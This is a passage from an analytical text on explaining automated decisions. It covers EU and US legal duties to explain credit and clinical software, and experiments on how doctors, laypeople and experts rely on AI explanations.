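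Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled against the company in October 2019. CK asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the company had done enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the judgment.

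The information CK did receive was also hard to reconcile with the refusal. It indicated that her credit standing was very good, but she had been refused based on an assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month.

A second Austrian court appointed an expert to determine what information CK should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores that the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required information of this kind.

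### Why a formula is not enough

The Court of Justice began with the word "meaningful", which the GDPR's language versions translate differently. The Dutch word means useful, the Romanian one means relevant, and the Spanish and Polish ones emphasize importance. In English and German, the word can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a company has to satisfy all of them.

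The Court then reasoned that CK needed the information to exercise her right to contest the decision, which she couldn't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The Court concluded that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form.

Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The expert's list might have suited an auditor, but CK would have had to work out the reasons for herself. The Court also held that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

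The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. For example, a company might tell an applicant that she scored 480, needed 520, and would have scored 530 without the two payments she missed last year. She could understand this without seeing the formula, and she could object if she had never missed a payment.

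A counterfactual can be useful even when it describes something she can't change. Suppose the company told her she would have passed with a different address. She might not be able to move, but she could ask whether it was fair to judge her by where she lived. This is close to the moral case for a minimum explanation, which is that people need to be able to plan ahead and challenge decisions.

The words "actually applied" require the explanation to match the calculation that was used. Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it got from the very good rating it had described to the poor one that counted against CK. A simple and plausible account of some other calculation would not comply. The Court therefore let the form of the explanation depend on the audience, but required it to be just as truthful for a layperson.

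### Trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket rule, because someone has to weigh the competing rights in each case. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or court handling the case, which decides how much the applicant may see (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

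This makes the authority a second audience. It may need the formula to judge the company's claim, while the applicant needs a simple explanation she can use. The authority may also be able to compare the two and notice that the explanation misdescribes the calculation, which the applicant could rarely do alone.

However, the arrangement applies only when the company claims that some of the information is protected. If it gives the applicant a clear but false explanation, nobody else automatically sees the formula. She would have to suspect a problem and complain to the data protection authority, which can demand the information. CK had an unusually good reason to suspect one, because the explanation contradicted the result.

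### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must explain their decision to everyone they turn down for personal credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, apply whether a bank manager or a neural network made the decision. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision.

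A lender that refuses an applicant can state its reasons at once or tell her that she has a right to them. If it only tells her of the right, she has 60 days to ask and the lender has another 30 days to answer. If both sides use all the time the rule allows, including the lender's initial 30 days to decide, she could wait up to 120 days from her application for the reasons.

Regulation B requires a lender's reasons for denying credit to be specific and to include the principal ones. The lender can't just say that the applicant didn't meet its internal standards or that her score was too low. Kyle Behm, who learned only that he had scored "red" on a personality test, would have been entitled to a more specific reason if he had been applying for a loan. The official commentary on the rule says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant, and it requires the reasons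 to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored.

This again requires fidelity, but little detail. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that she hadn't lived at her address long enough.

Identifying the principal reasons takes some judgement too. For scoring systems, the commentary allows a lender to compare the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for people who only just passed or the average for all applicants. A simple scoring system with made-up numbers and a pass mark of 98 shows how much the choice can matter.

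| Factor | This applicant | Average for people who just passed | Average for all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 30 | 40 | 55 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 35 | 36 |
| Length of employment | 10 | 25 | 27 |
| Total | 55 | 100 | 118 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant falls furthest behind on debt (20 points) and employment (15). Compared with everyone, she falls furthest behind on payment history (25) and debt (21). If the lender reports the two largest gaps, it would list employment as a main reason under the first method and payment history under the second, even though the model and the applicant are the same. Neither notice would include the fact that she was 43 points short, or what would make up the shortfall.

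Explaining a lending decision is harder with a neural network, which doesn't award a fixed number of points for each factor. The lender has to estimate how much each input contributed, and many methods for doing this compare the applicant with someone else. A notice might be specific and clearly written but depend on a choice of comparison that the applicant isn't told about.

### The withdrawn circulars on algorithms

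The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the regulator responsible for Regulation B, tried to remove doubts about such models in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, and that they can't use a model too opaque for them to do this. According to *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, a summary by the law firm Krieg DeVault, the circular covered the use of machine learning in any part of a credit decision.

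A second circular, 2023-03, covered the sample forms that lenders use for refusals. The forms list common reasons, but a modern model may use data that the list doesn't cover. The CFPB thought a phrase such as "purchasing history" would probably be too vague if the lender had cut someone's credit because of particular purchases.

The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, the day the agency published *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). That notice covered 67 documents on many subjects, so it wasn't a specific judgement that the CFPB had been wrong about algorithms. Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025) quotes the agency's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

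The withdrawal has limited effect because the circulars interpreted duties that already existed. Regulation B still requires specific reasons, and its notes on the sample forms warn lenders against ticking the closest item on the checklist if it wasn't the real reason. The NCLC (2025), a US consumer-law centre, explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court.

Lenders no longer have a clear statement of how the regulator would apply the rule to machine learning. A bank that gives "purchasing history" as a reason can now argue more easily that it is specific enough. The bank must still give the applicant the principal reasons, so the dispute would be about how much detail she needs.

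### When a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation

US medical law handles explanations differently. Instead of requiring every developer to explain its software, the law exempts some software from regulation as a medical device if a clinician can check its reasoning. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 introduced the exemption, which has four conditions:

1. The software doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
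2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a diagnosis in a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. Its purpose includes enabling that professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 6 January and reissued with a minor correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can meet the fourth condition in other ways, but it gives a fairly detailed account of what a clinician needs.

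A clinician needs to know which patients the software is for, what information it uses, and how its developers built and tested it. The description should be in plain language and include enough detail about the data for her to judge whether they represent her own patients. For each recommendation, the software should also show relevant facts about the patient and flag missing or unexpected data. The FDA wants developers to put the most useful information first and make further detail available, so that clinicians aren't overloaded.

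Two of the FDA's examples show how much the fourth condition can require. One tool ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies. It can meet the condition because it identifies the studies closest to the patient's case, summarises how strong they are and provides the full reports. Another tool suggests what to do after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and the clinician has enough time to think. It still fails the condition because she can't find out exactly which information it used, whether the developers tested it on separate data or which variables most influenced the recommendation.

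FDA officials explained at a March 2026 town hall, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that a large language model can also meet the condition if it sufficiently enables independent review. However, a good explanation can't make up for failing another condition. The retinal system in the assurance example analyses scans, so it would remain a medical device however clearly its tissue map showed what it had found. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers also remains a device, because the third condition covers only recommendations to health professionals.

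### When there is no time to review it

The FDA doesn't accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth condition. Urgency makes automation bias worse, and a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so a developer can't solve the problem by writing a better explanation.

The guidance contains several pairs of examples in which the purpose is similar but the urgency differs:

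| FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | FDA continues to regulate the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts a patient's future risk of a cardiovascular event | Predicts the risk in the next 24 hours |
| Recommends a course of care for chronic low back pain | Recommends one for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Uses near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or in hospital, so that staff can act immediately |

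The examples on the left assume that the software meets every condition except the third, and that only one recommendation is clinically appropriate.

The FDA hasn't set a number of minutes or hours that makes a decision time-critical. At the FDA's 2022 webinar *Clinical Decision Support Software*, Mark Sendak of Duke asked whether developers could make predictions further ahead to give clinicians time to read the relevant research. An official replied that there was no single cut-off because it depends on the condition and on where in the health system the clinician works. In 2026 the FDA added that some predictions about the next 24 hours may still qualify, and that working in acute care doesn't automatically disqualify a tool.

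This makes sense clinically, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Twelve hours may be plenty of time for a doctor to review a recommendation when adjusting a treatment, but not when arranging an operation. The developer has to find out how long people spend on the decision and what else they must do in that time.

The FDA's guidance changed in two important ways between 2022 and 2026. First, software for time-critical decisions used to fail both the third and fourth conditions. The FDA no longer considers urgency under the third, but it still does under the fourth, so such software remains a device. Second, software that gives one specific recommendation instead of a list of options still fails the third condition, but the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions.

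The second change lets a tool that offers only one option avoid enforcement. Officials warned in 2022 that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information, so clinicians' ability to review the tool's reasoning becomes a more important protection against over-reliance. Clinicians can't provide that protection for urgent decisions, so the FDA keeps its own oversight for those decisions.

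### What each recipient is owed

| Recipient | Moment | Required content |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation deploying a high-risk system (AI Act, Article 13) | Before and during use | Instructions on purpose, accuracy, limits and interpreting outputs |
| Person overseeing it (AI Act, Article 14) | During use | The means to interpret outputs, notice faults and override the system |
| Person affected by a decision (AI Act, Article 86) | Afterwards, on request | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
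| Person subject to an automated decision (GDPR) | On request, normally within a month | The procedure and principles actually applied, in an intelligible form |
| Data protection authority or court (GDPR) | When a company claims that information is protected | The protected information itself |
| Applicant refused credit (US) | Within 30 days of a completed application, or later on request | Specific principal reasons |
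| Clinician (US, as a condition of exemption) | Before a decision, with time to review | The inputs, methods and evidence, and how they apply to the patient |

These rules are good evidence of what legislators and courts think people are entitled to, but not of whether the explanations work. None of them specifies what share of recipients must understand an explanation. The US medical exemption depends on what developers intend the software to let clinicians do, so a tool could qualify even if busy clinicians seldom looked at the reasons it gives. The FDA may ask about usability testing when it has doubts, but it doesn't recommend any particular test.

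A right to an explanation also does not guarantee that a person will get one. CK won a final judgment in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still in court trying to enforce it.

An explanation that complies with the law may still leave out what its recipient most wants to know. A US credit notice resembles a list of important inputs, while the Court of Justice suggested a counterfactual. Neither answers every question an applicant might have, and Xuan and colleagues found that people often fill such gaps with wrong guesses. Their participants were judging someone else's application, however, and people might read more carefully when their own loan is at stake. A regulator could test this by asking refused applicants, after they read their notices, what had counted against them and what they would need to change.

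## Experiments on who receives the explanation

Researchers can test whether an explanation works for its audience by keeping a model's outputs the same and changing either the explanation or the people who read it. What they count as working varies from one experiment to another:

- Satisfaction is how much people like an explanation, or feel that they understand and trust it.
- Predicting the model means working out what it will do with a new case.
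- Decision accuracy is how often people reach the right answer with the model's help.
- Over-reliance is following the model when it is wrong.

People's reported reliance can also differ from their actual reliance, so *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) measured both.

Decision accuracy and over-reliance can increase together. Suppose a model is right in a share *m* of cases. People reach the right answer in a share *g* of the cases where the model is right, and in a share *r* of the cases where it is wrong. Then:

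accuracy of decisions = *mg* + (1 − *m*)*r*

An explanation that makes people trust the model may raise *g* and lower *r*. If the model is usually right, their decisions become more accurate overall, even though they catch fewer of its mistakes.

### Doctors and language models

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each. Each case had a short description and at least one scan, and the radiologists typed their own diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a language model now more than three years old. The 95% intervals below show the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

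| Output | How often the model was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with working alone | How often they followed the model when its diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short reason | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
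| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Only the step-by-step reasoning was clearly better than working alone. It also beat the single diagnosis by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2), but part of that advantage may have come from better advice, because the model got 16 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it didn't. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. They found no significant benefit when they looked only at cases where all three outputs were equally right or wrong, although this removed cases in which the model's help had made the most difference.

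They conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The last column of the table gives little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong advice about 30% of the time with or without the reasoning. The comparison is rough, because the model didn't make the same mistakes in each format, but it suggests that most of the gain came from radiologists making better use of correct advice.

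The ranked list led to far more over-reliance. This might surprise designers, because doctors often compare several possible diagnoses themselves. Length alone doesn't explain it, as the list averaged 209 words and the reasoning 189. Radiologists ended up with the model's mistake in about 6% of all cases with the reasoning, 6–8% with the single diagnosis and 22–28% with the list. These figures are each format's error rate multiplied by how often radiologists followed its errors.

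People can over-rely on a model even when it cites sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians who assess skin conditions each made 16 decisions using a model that cited passages to support its answers. They weren't told in their invitations that some answers and citations were wrong. As the title indicates, the model made the physicians more accurate but also led them to rely on it when they shouldn't have.

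### Highlighted images

Before language models could write explanations, researchers mostly tested highlighted images on doctors. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map. The gain from adding the map wasn't statistically significant. The neurosurgeons went through the conditions one after another, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

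Doctors with less training in reading images might gain more from an explanation. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) tested this by comparing 106 radiologists with 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine. Each case came with written findings and a diagnosis, and some also had arrows on the X-ray marking the area that led to the diagnosis. The arrows improved the average accuracy of the non-radiologists by 5.66% (*p* = 0.042) and of the radiologists by 3.41% (*p* = 0.120). The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the arrows had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its *p*-value is below 0.05.

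The experiment can't establish which group benefited more from the arrows. Only the non-radiologists' gain was statistically significant, but the gap between the two groups' gains is 2.25 points, with a 95% interval of about −5 to 9 by a rough calculation from the *p*-values. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of five points, the researchers would have needed nearly 900 doctors, about four times as many as they had. The radiologists also had less room to improve.

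A bigger problem is that Gaube and colleagues counted a doctor as accurate if she agreed with the advice, all of which was correct. If the arrows had persuaded every doctor to agree with everything, measured accuracy would have been perfect. A senior radiologist had also prepared all the advice and arrows, including those that participants thought came from an AI. The experiment shows that pointing to the right place can help people accept a correct diagnosis, but it can't show whether they would over-rely on the advice. Gaube and colleagues think doctors probably would have done so if some of the advice had been wrong, because doctors in their previous study with the same X-rays often failed to reject wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* has the same limitation, since it also used only correct advice.

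An experiment at the University of Michigan included bad advice. The researchers asked 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused patients' acute breathing failure. Clinicians saw some predictions from an ordinary model and some from a deliberately biased one, and about half of them also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. Without any model, they were right 73.0% of the time. The predictions changed their accuracy by these amounts:

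| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Michigan Engineering shows a case where the biased model diagnosed pneumonia from signs of age, such as low bone density. The explanation highlighted areas outside the lungs, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it. This was a fairly easy test of whether an explanation can expose an error, because the fault was visible on the image.

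The explanations recovered about 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, with a 95% interval of −2.7 to 7.2. That range includes both no benefit and a benefit large enough to recover more than half of the lost accuracy, so we shouldn't conclude that the explanations were useless. But clinicians who saw them did much worse than clinicians with no model, so a hospital couldn't rely on explanations like these to protect patients from a biased model.

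### A formula that laypeople could follow

Saliency maps only approximate what a model does, so Rudin might blame them for the Michigan result and recommend a transparent model. An older set of experiments tested whether such a model would help laypeople. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 people online to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. The model used either two or eight inputs, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. All versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so any differences in how people used them came from the presentation.

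The formula was the model itself, which meant there was no doubt about its fidelity. The two-input version added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. It ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The first experiment, with 1,250 people, produced a different verdict on each outcome:

| Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|
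| Confidence in the model | 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale with the two-input formula than with the hidden eight-input model |
| Predicting the model | Best with the two-input formula (*p* < 0.001) |
| Accuracy on ordinary apartments | No meaningful difference between the four presentations |
| Correcting the price of the three-bathroom apartment | Worse for people who saw a formula (*p* = 0.003) |

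The explanation helped people predict the model but not catch its errors, so whether it succeeded depends on which of these it was meant to do. The second experiment, with lower prices, gave nearly the same results, except that the difference in confidence was no longer significant.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula distracted people from the unusual apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who then saw a formula were no worse than the others at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some screens included a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms. People who saw the formula again did worse when there was no message, but the difference was not significant when there was one.

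The amount of information mattered too. In the first two experiments, the people who saw the eight-input formula had the most information and were the worst at predicting the model's output. A person could work through that formula on paper, so it would probably pass Lipton's test of transparency, but few people are likely to do that while pricing a series of apartments.

The researchers had used the formula to design the unusual apartments. They could see how much weight it gave to bathrooms and work out where it would fail. Because they knew what to look for and had time to study the formula, it was interpretable enough for them to find its faults, but not for laypeople using it to price apartments. On this evidence, Rudin's case for transparent models is stronger for people who check a model than for those who use its outputs.

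### Explanations people can check

Later research supports the finding that explanations don't reliably improve decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, in which explanations based on features or rules often helped no more than the prediction alone. It also reports that persuasive explanations written by a language model increased people's reliance on the model's predictions without making their decisions meaningfully more accurate, and people were no better at judging when they were right.

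The results in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) are much more encouraging. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, with help from a model that was right only 60% of the time.

| Help given | Agreed with the model when it was right | Reached the right answer when it was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
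| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with a language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The language model's explanations raised accuracy by 24 points compared with the answer alone. By the formula at the start of this section, 16 of those points came from using correct answers more often (0.6 × 26.7) and eight came from recovering from wrong ones (0.4 × 20). Participants who received these explanations were the only group to do better than the model on its own, and they gave their explanations the best ratings for clarity, understanding and trust. They still recovered from fewer than half of the model's errors.

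The difference may arise because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of the explanation against the question and find any errors. Nobody can check a prediction about a patient's recovery that way. If this is the reason, an explanation's value depends heavily on whether its readers have the knowledge and information to verify it. For example, a radiologist can check a claim about a scan that a patient would have to take on trust.

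### Experts and novices

Experts should be better at checking explanations of their own subject, but they may also dismiss good advice. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how experienced tutors and non-tutors recruited online made tutoring decisions with an AI's suggestions. The novices trusted the suggestions more, which made them more accurate overall but also more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. The tutors sometimes rejected correct suggestions. When the AI gave written reasons, people accepted more of its suggestions, both correct and wrong.

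A finding that novices did better than experts may therefore depend mostly on how often the model was right. For example, novices might reach the right answer in 95% of the cases where the model is right and 20% of those where it is wrong, while experts might do so in 80% and 50%.

| How often the model is right | Novices' accuracy | Experts' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.5% | 77% |
| 67% | 70% | 70% |
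| 50% | 57.5% | 65% |

The people are the same in every row, but with an excellent model the experts lose more by rejecting good advice than they gain by catching errors, and with a poor model they gain more than they lose. In this example, the novices need an explanation that makes errors easier to notice, while the experts need good reasons to accept correct advice. An explanation designed to persuade doubtful experts could make novices over-rely on the model even more.

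*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes the same pattern in earlier research, but it defines experts by how expert they feel rather than by their credentials. This difference matters when developers group their users, because a confident novice might discount advice as readily as a specialist does, without the knowledge to justify it. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often reviewed the AI's work critically, while novices more often copied it or delegated tasks to the AI.

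Experts sometimes gain at least as much as non-experts. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung-cancer specialists and ten other doctors judged cases first alone and then with a model's predictions and explanations. On one of the two tasks, the share of positive cases that doctors identified (sensitivity) rose from 0.68 to 0.83 among the specialists and from 0.77 to 0.90 among the others. But no doctor saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone might have produced the whole improvement.

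Experts and laypeople can also disagree about whether an explanation is good. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to medical questions. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated them more accurate and complete. With Gemini, the answers physicians rated more accurate tended to earn more trust from laypeople. With 15 raters, either pattern could easily be due to chance. Still, a developer who asks only doctors to approve an explanation won't find out whether patients can understand it.

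A developer also can't learn from laypeople's approval whether an explanation would help doctors. The review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 118 non-experts saw counterfactual explanations or one of two other kinds. The counterfactuals got better ratings for understanding, trust and satisfaction. This is good evidence of what laypeople like, but radiologists might prefer something else, and neither group's preference would show which explanation leads to better diagnoses.

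### Knowledge of machine learning

People who understand machine learning might be expected to read explanations more critically. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 US students taking an AI course with 83 people recruited online who had no knowledge of AI or programming. The groups were similar in age and education. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food. The robots made exactly the same moves but accompanied them with different explanations:

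- one gave reasons for its actions in ordinary language
- one stated each action without a reason
- one displayed a list of unlabelled numbers

The numbers were the program's estimates of how useful each possible action would be, but the participants didn't know what the numbers meant or which action each one belonged to. They ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly each seemed, how confident they were in it, and how willing they were to give it a second chance.

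The AI students ranked the robot that gave reasons above the other two on all five measures. Friendliness was the only measure on which participants without an AI background clearly preferred it to the robot that only stated its actions. The students also rated the robot that gave numbers as more intelligent than the one that stated its actions (*p* = 0.011), but less understandable (*p* = 0.002). Participants without an AI background did not rate any robot as significantly more intelligent than another.

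Both groups trusted the numbers too much, but for different reasons. According to VentureBeat's *Even experts are too quick to rely on AI explanations, study finds* (2021), the AI students often gave mathematical information more value than it deserved, while the others took the numbers as a sign of intelligence even when they couldn't understand them. Training in machine learning may therefore replace one mistake with another. A developer who likes a numerical display shouldn't assume that it helps her or her users.

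However, Ehsan and colleagues measured impressions, not decisions. Students who ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent might still have refused to follow its advice. The students were also early in their training, and engineers who work with such numbers every day might be more cautious.

In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, among doctors with similar task expertise, those who rated their own knowledge of AI one point higher on a five-point scale had 1.34 times the odds of an accurate diagnosis (95% interval 1.01 to 1.77). If doctors with the lower rating were right 85% of the time, those one point higher would be right about 88% of the time. But accuracy meant agreeing with correct advice, so doctors who claimed to know more about AI may simply have been more willing to accept the advice.

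Medical and technical expertise probably help with different parts of judging an explanation. The Michigan clinicians knew that bone density doesn't indicate pneumonia, but some may not have realised that highlighting on the bones meant the model was using the wrong evidence. An engineer might have understood the highlighting immediately but not recognised the anatomy under it. None of these experiments varied the two kinds of knowledge independently. Researchers could do so by teaching half of a group of clinicians to interpret saliency maps, then comparing how often each half accepts a biased prediction. In Xuan and colleagues' experiment with credit scores, practice made laypeople better at noticing what they couldn't learn from an explanation, which gives some reason to expect that the training would help.

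### From one session to everyday use

Most of these experiments lasted one short session. Gaube and colleagues told doctors that theirs would take 10 to 15 minutes, and Ehsan and colleagues' participants took about half an hour. Someone who uses a system for a year might learn where it fails, or might stop reading its explanations. The doctors in Gaube and colleagues' experiment also knew that their answers wouldn't affect a real patient, and they might have been more careful if they had been treating one.

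Errors were much more common in these experiments than they should be in practice. GPT-4's main diagnosis was wrong in 20% to 35% of Spitzer and colleagues' cases, depending on the format, and a hospital would presumably reject a system that failed so often. A doctor using a system that is wrong once in 200 cases may get correct advice for weeks before seeing an error, and may be less alert to it than someone who has seen several in an hour.

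Another difficulty is that experts rarely take part in studies of AI-assisted decisions, even when the decisions require expertise, according to a survey cited in *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025). Researchers often recruit the general public instead because it is easier. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) did this for a task of checking information from science articles, and warns that professional data curators may be less inclined to accept a language model's explanations.

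These experiments compare one explanation with another or with none, so they can show which works better but not whether the better one is good enough. In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning gave the same wrong diagnosis as the model in about 6% of all cases. A hospital might accept that rate for routine work if a second radiologist reviews every scan, but might not if it depends on a single doctor overnight.

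## Experiments on timing, time pressure and operating conditions

To measure how much time and setting matter, researchers have to keep the audience and the explanation the same and change when the explanation arrives, how long people have to use it, or the conditions they work in. Several experiments on driving and medical decisions have tried this, but they often changed something else too.

### Before or after a car acts

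Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested the timing of explanations on 32 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself, and nobody had to take over. Each person went on four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each drive the car did three unexpected but reasonable things, such as changing lanes or taking a new route. On one drive it gave no explanation. On another, a voice explained each action seven seconds beforehand; on another, it explained each action within a second afterwards; and on another, it gave a reason and then asked for permission.

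Du and colleagues found that participants trusted the car more when the explanation came beforehand than when it came afterwards (*p* = 0.018) or not at all (*p* = 0.013). When the researchers averaged the "before" and "after" drives, explanations made no significant difference to trust, so the benefit seemed to depend on timing. They found no significant effect on anxiety or mental effort.

However, each drive had different events. On the drive with explanations beforehand, the car slowed down behind an oversized vehicle, avoided heavy traffic and stopped for an approaching police car. On the drive with explanations afterwards, it changed lanes because a truck had stopped abruptly. People might trust a car less after a sudden lane change, whatever explanation they hear. Du and colleagues varied the order of the drives, but that doesn't solve the problem, because each type of explanation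 always came with the same events.

The car acted sensibly throughout the experiment, so it was reasonable for people to trust it. The experiment didn't test whether an explanation would raise trust just as much in a faulty car, which would be dangerous. Giving seven seconds' notice also requires the car to predict its own actions that far ahead, which is about 200 metres of travel at 65 miles an hour.

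A late explanation may still be useful. Du and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, by Körber and others, in which drivers heard an explanation after the car had asked them to take over. The explanation didn't significantly increase their trust, but they felt they understood better why the car had handed over control.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

When a model gives advice instead of acting, a designer can make people think about the problem before they see its answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such measures cognitive forcing functions. They asked online participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in pictures of meals, then replace it with a lower-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

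Some of the 199 participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice. The table shows how often people found the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

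The forcing functions reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people made slightly worse use of correct advice. By a rough calculation from the table, people with forcing functions were right in about 67% of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 72% for people who saw the advice at once. When the AI was wrong, they were still far more likely to miss the right ingredient than people who had no AI.

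Results did not differ significantly between deciding first, waiting and clicking a button. The delay may therefore matter less than any interruption to the habit of accepting an answer. The people who liked and trusted the AI most also tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a developer who chose the most popular design could easily increase over-reliance.

Experts may respond differently to being asked to decide first. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw an AI model's assessment with the X-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own diagnoses, which they could then change. The model gave a confidence score for each finding and put a red triangle beside any that scored 60% or more. The scores came without explanations, so the experiment tested only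 the timing of advice. Explanations might have had a different effect.

The red triangle makes it possible to see how much the advice influenced people, because a finding with a score of 59% is almost as likely to be real as one with 60%, but only the second gets a triangle.

| Model's confidence in a finding | Radiologists who saw the advice at once | Radiologists who decided first |
|---|---|---|
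| 55–59% (no triangle) | Reported it 20% of the time | Reported it 25% of the time |
| 60–65% (triangle) | Reported it 48% of the time | Reported it 40% of the time |

The difference between the rows is 28 points for radiologists who saw the advice at once and 15 points for those who decided first. Seeing the advice early probably made them follow it more, whether or not it was right. On findings about which radiologists usually agree, those who saw the advice at once were right 96% of the time when the model was right and 62% when it was wrong, compared with 94% and 66% for those who decided first. With so few radiologists, gaps of this size could be due to chance.

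Overall accuracy was 91% for the first group and 90% for the second. We can learn very little from these figures because only about 7% of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored about 93%.

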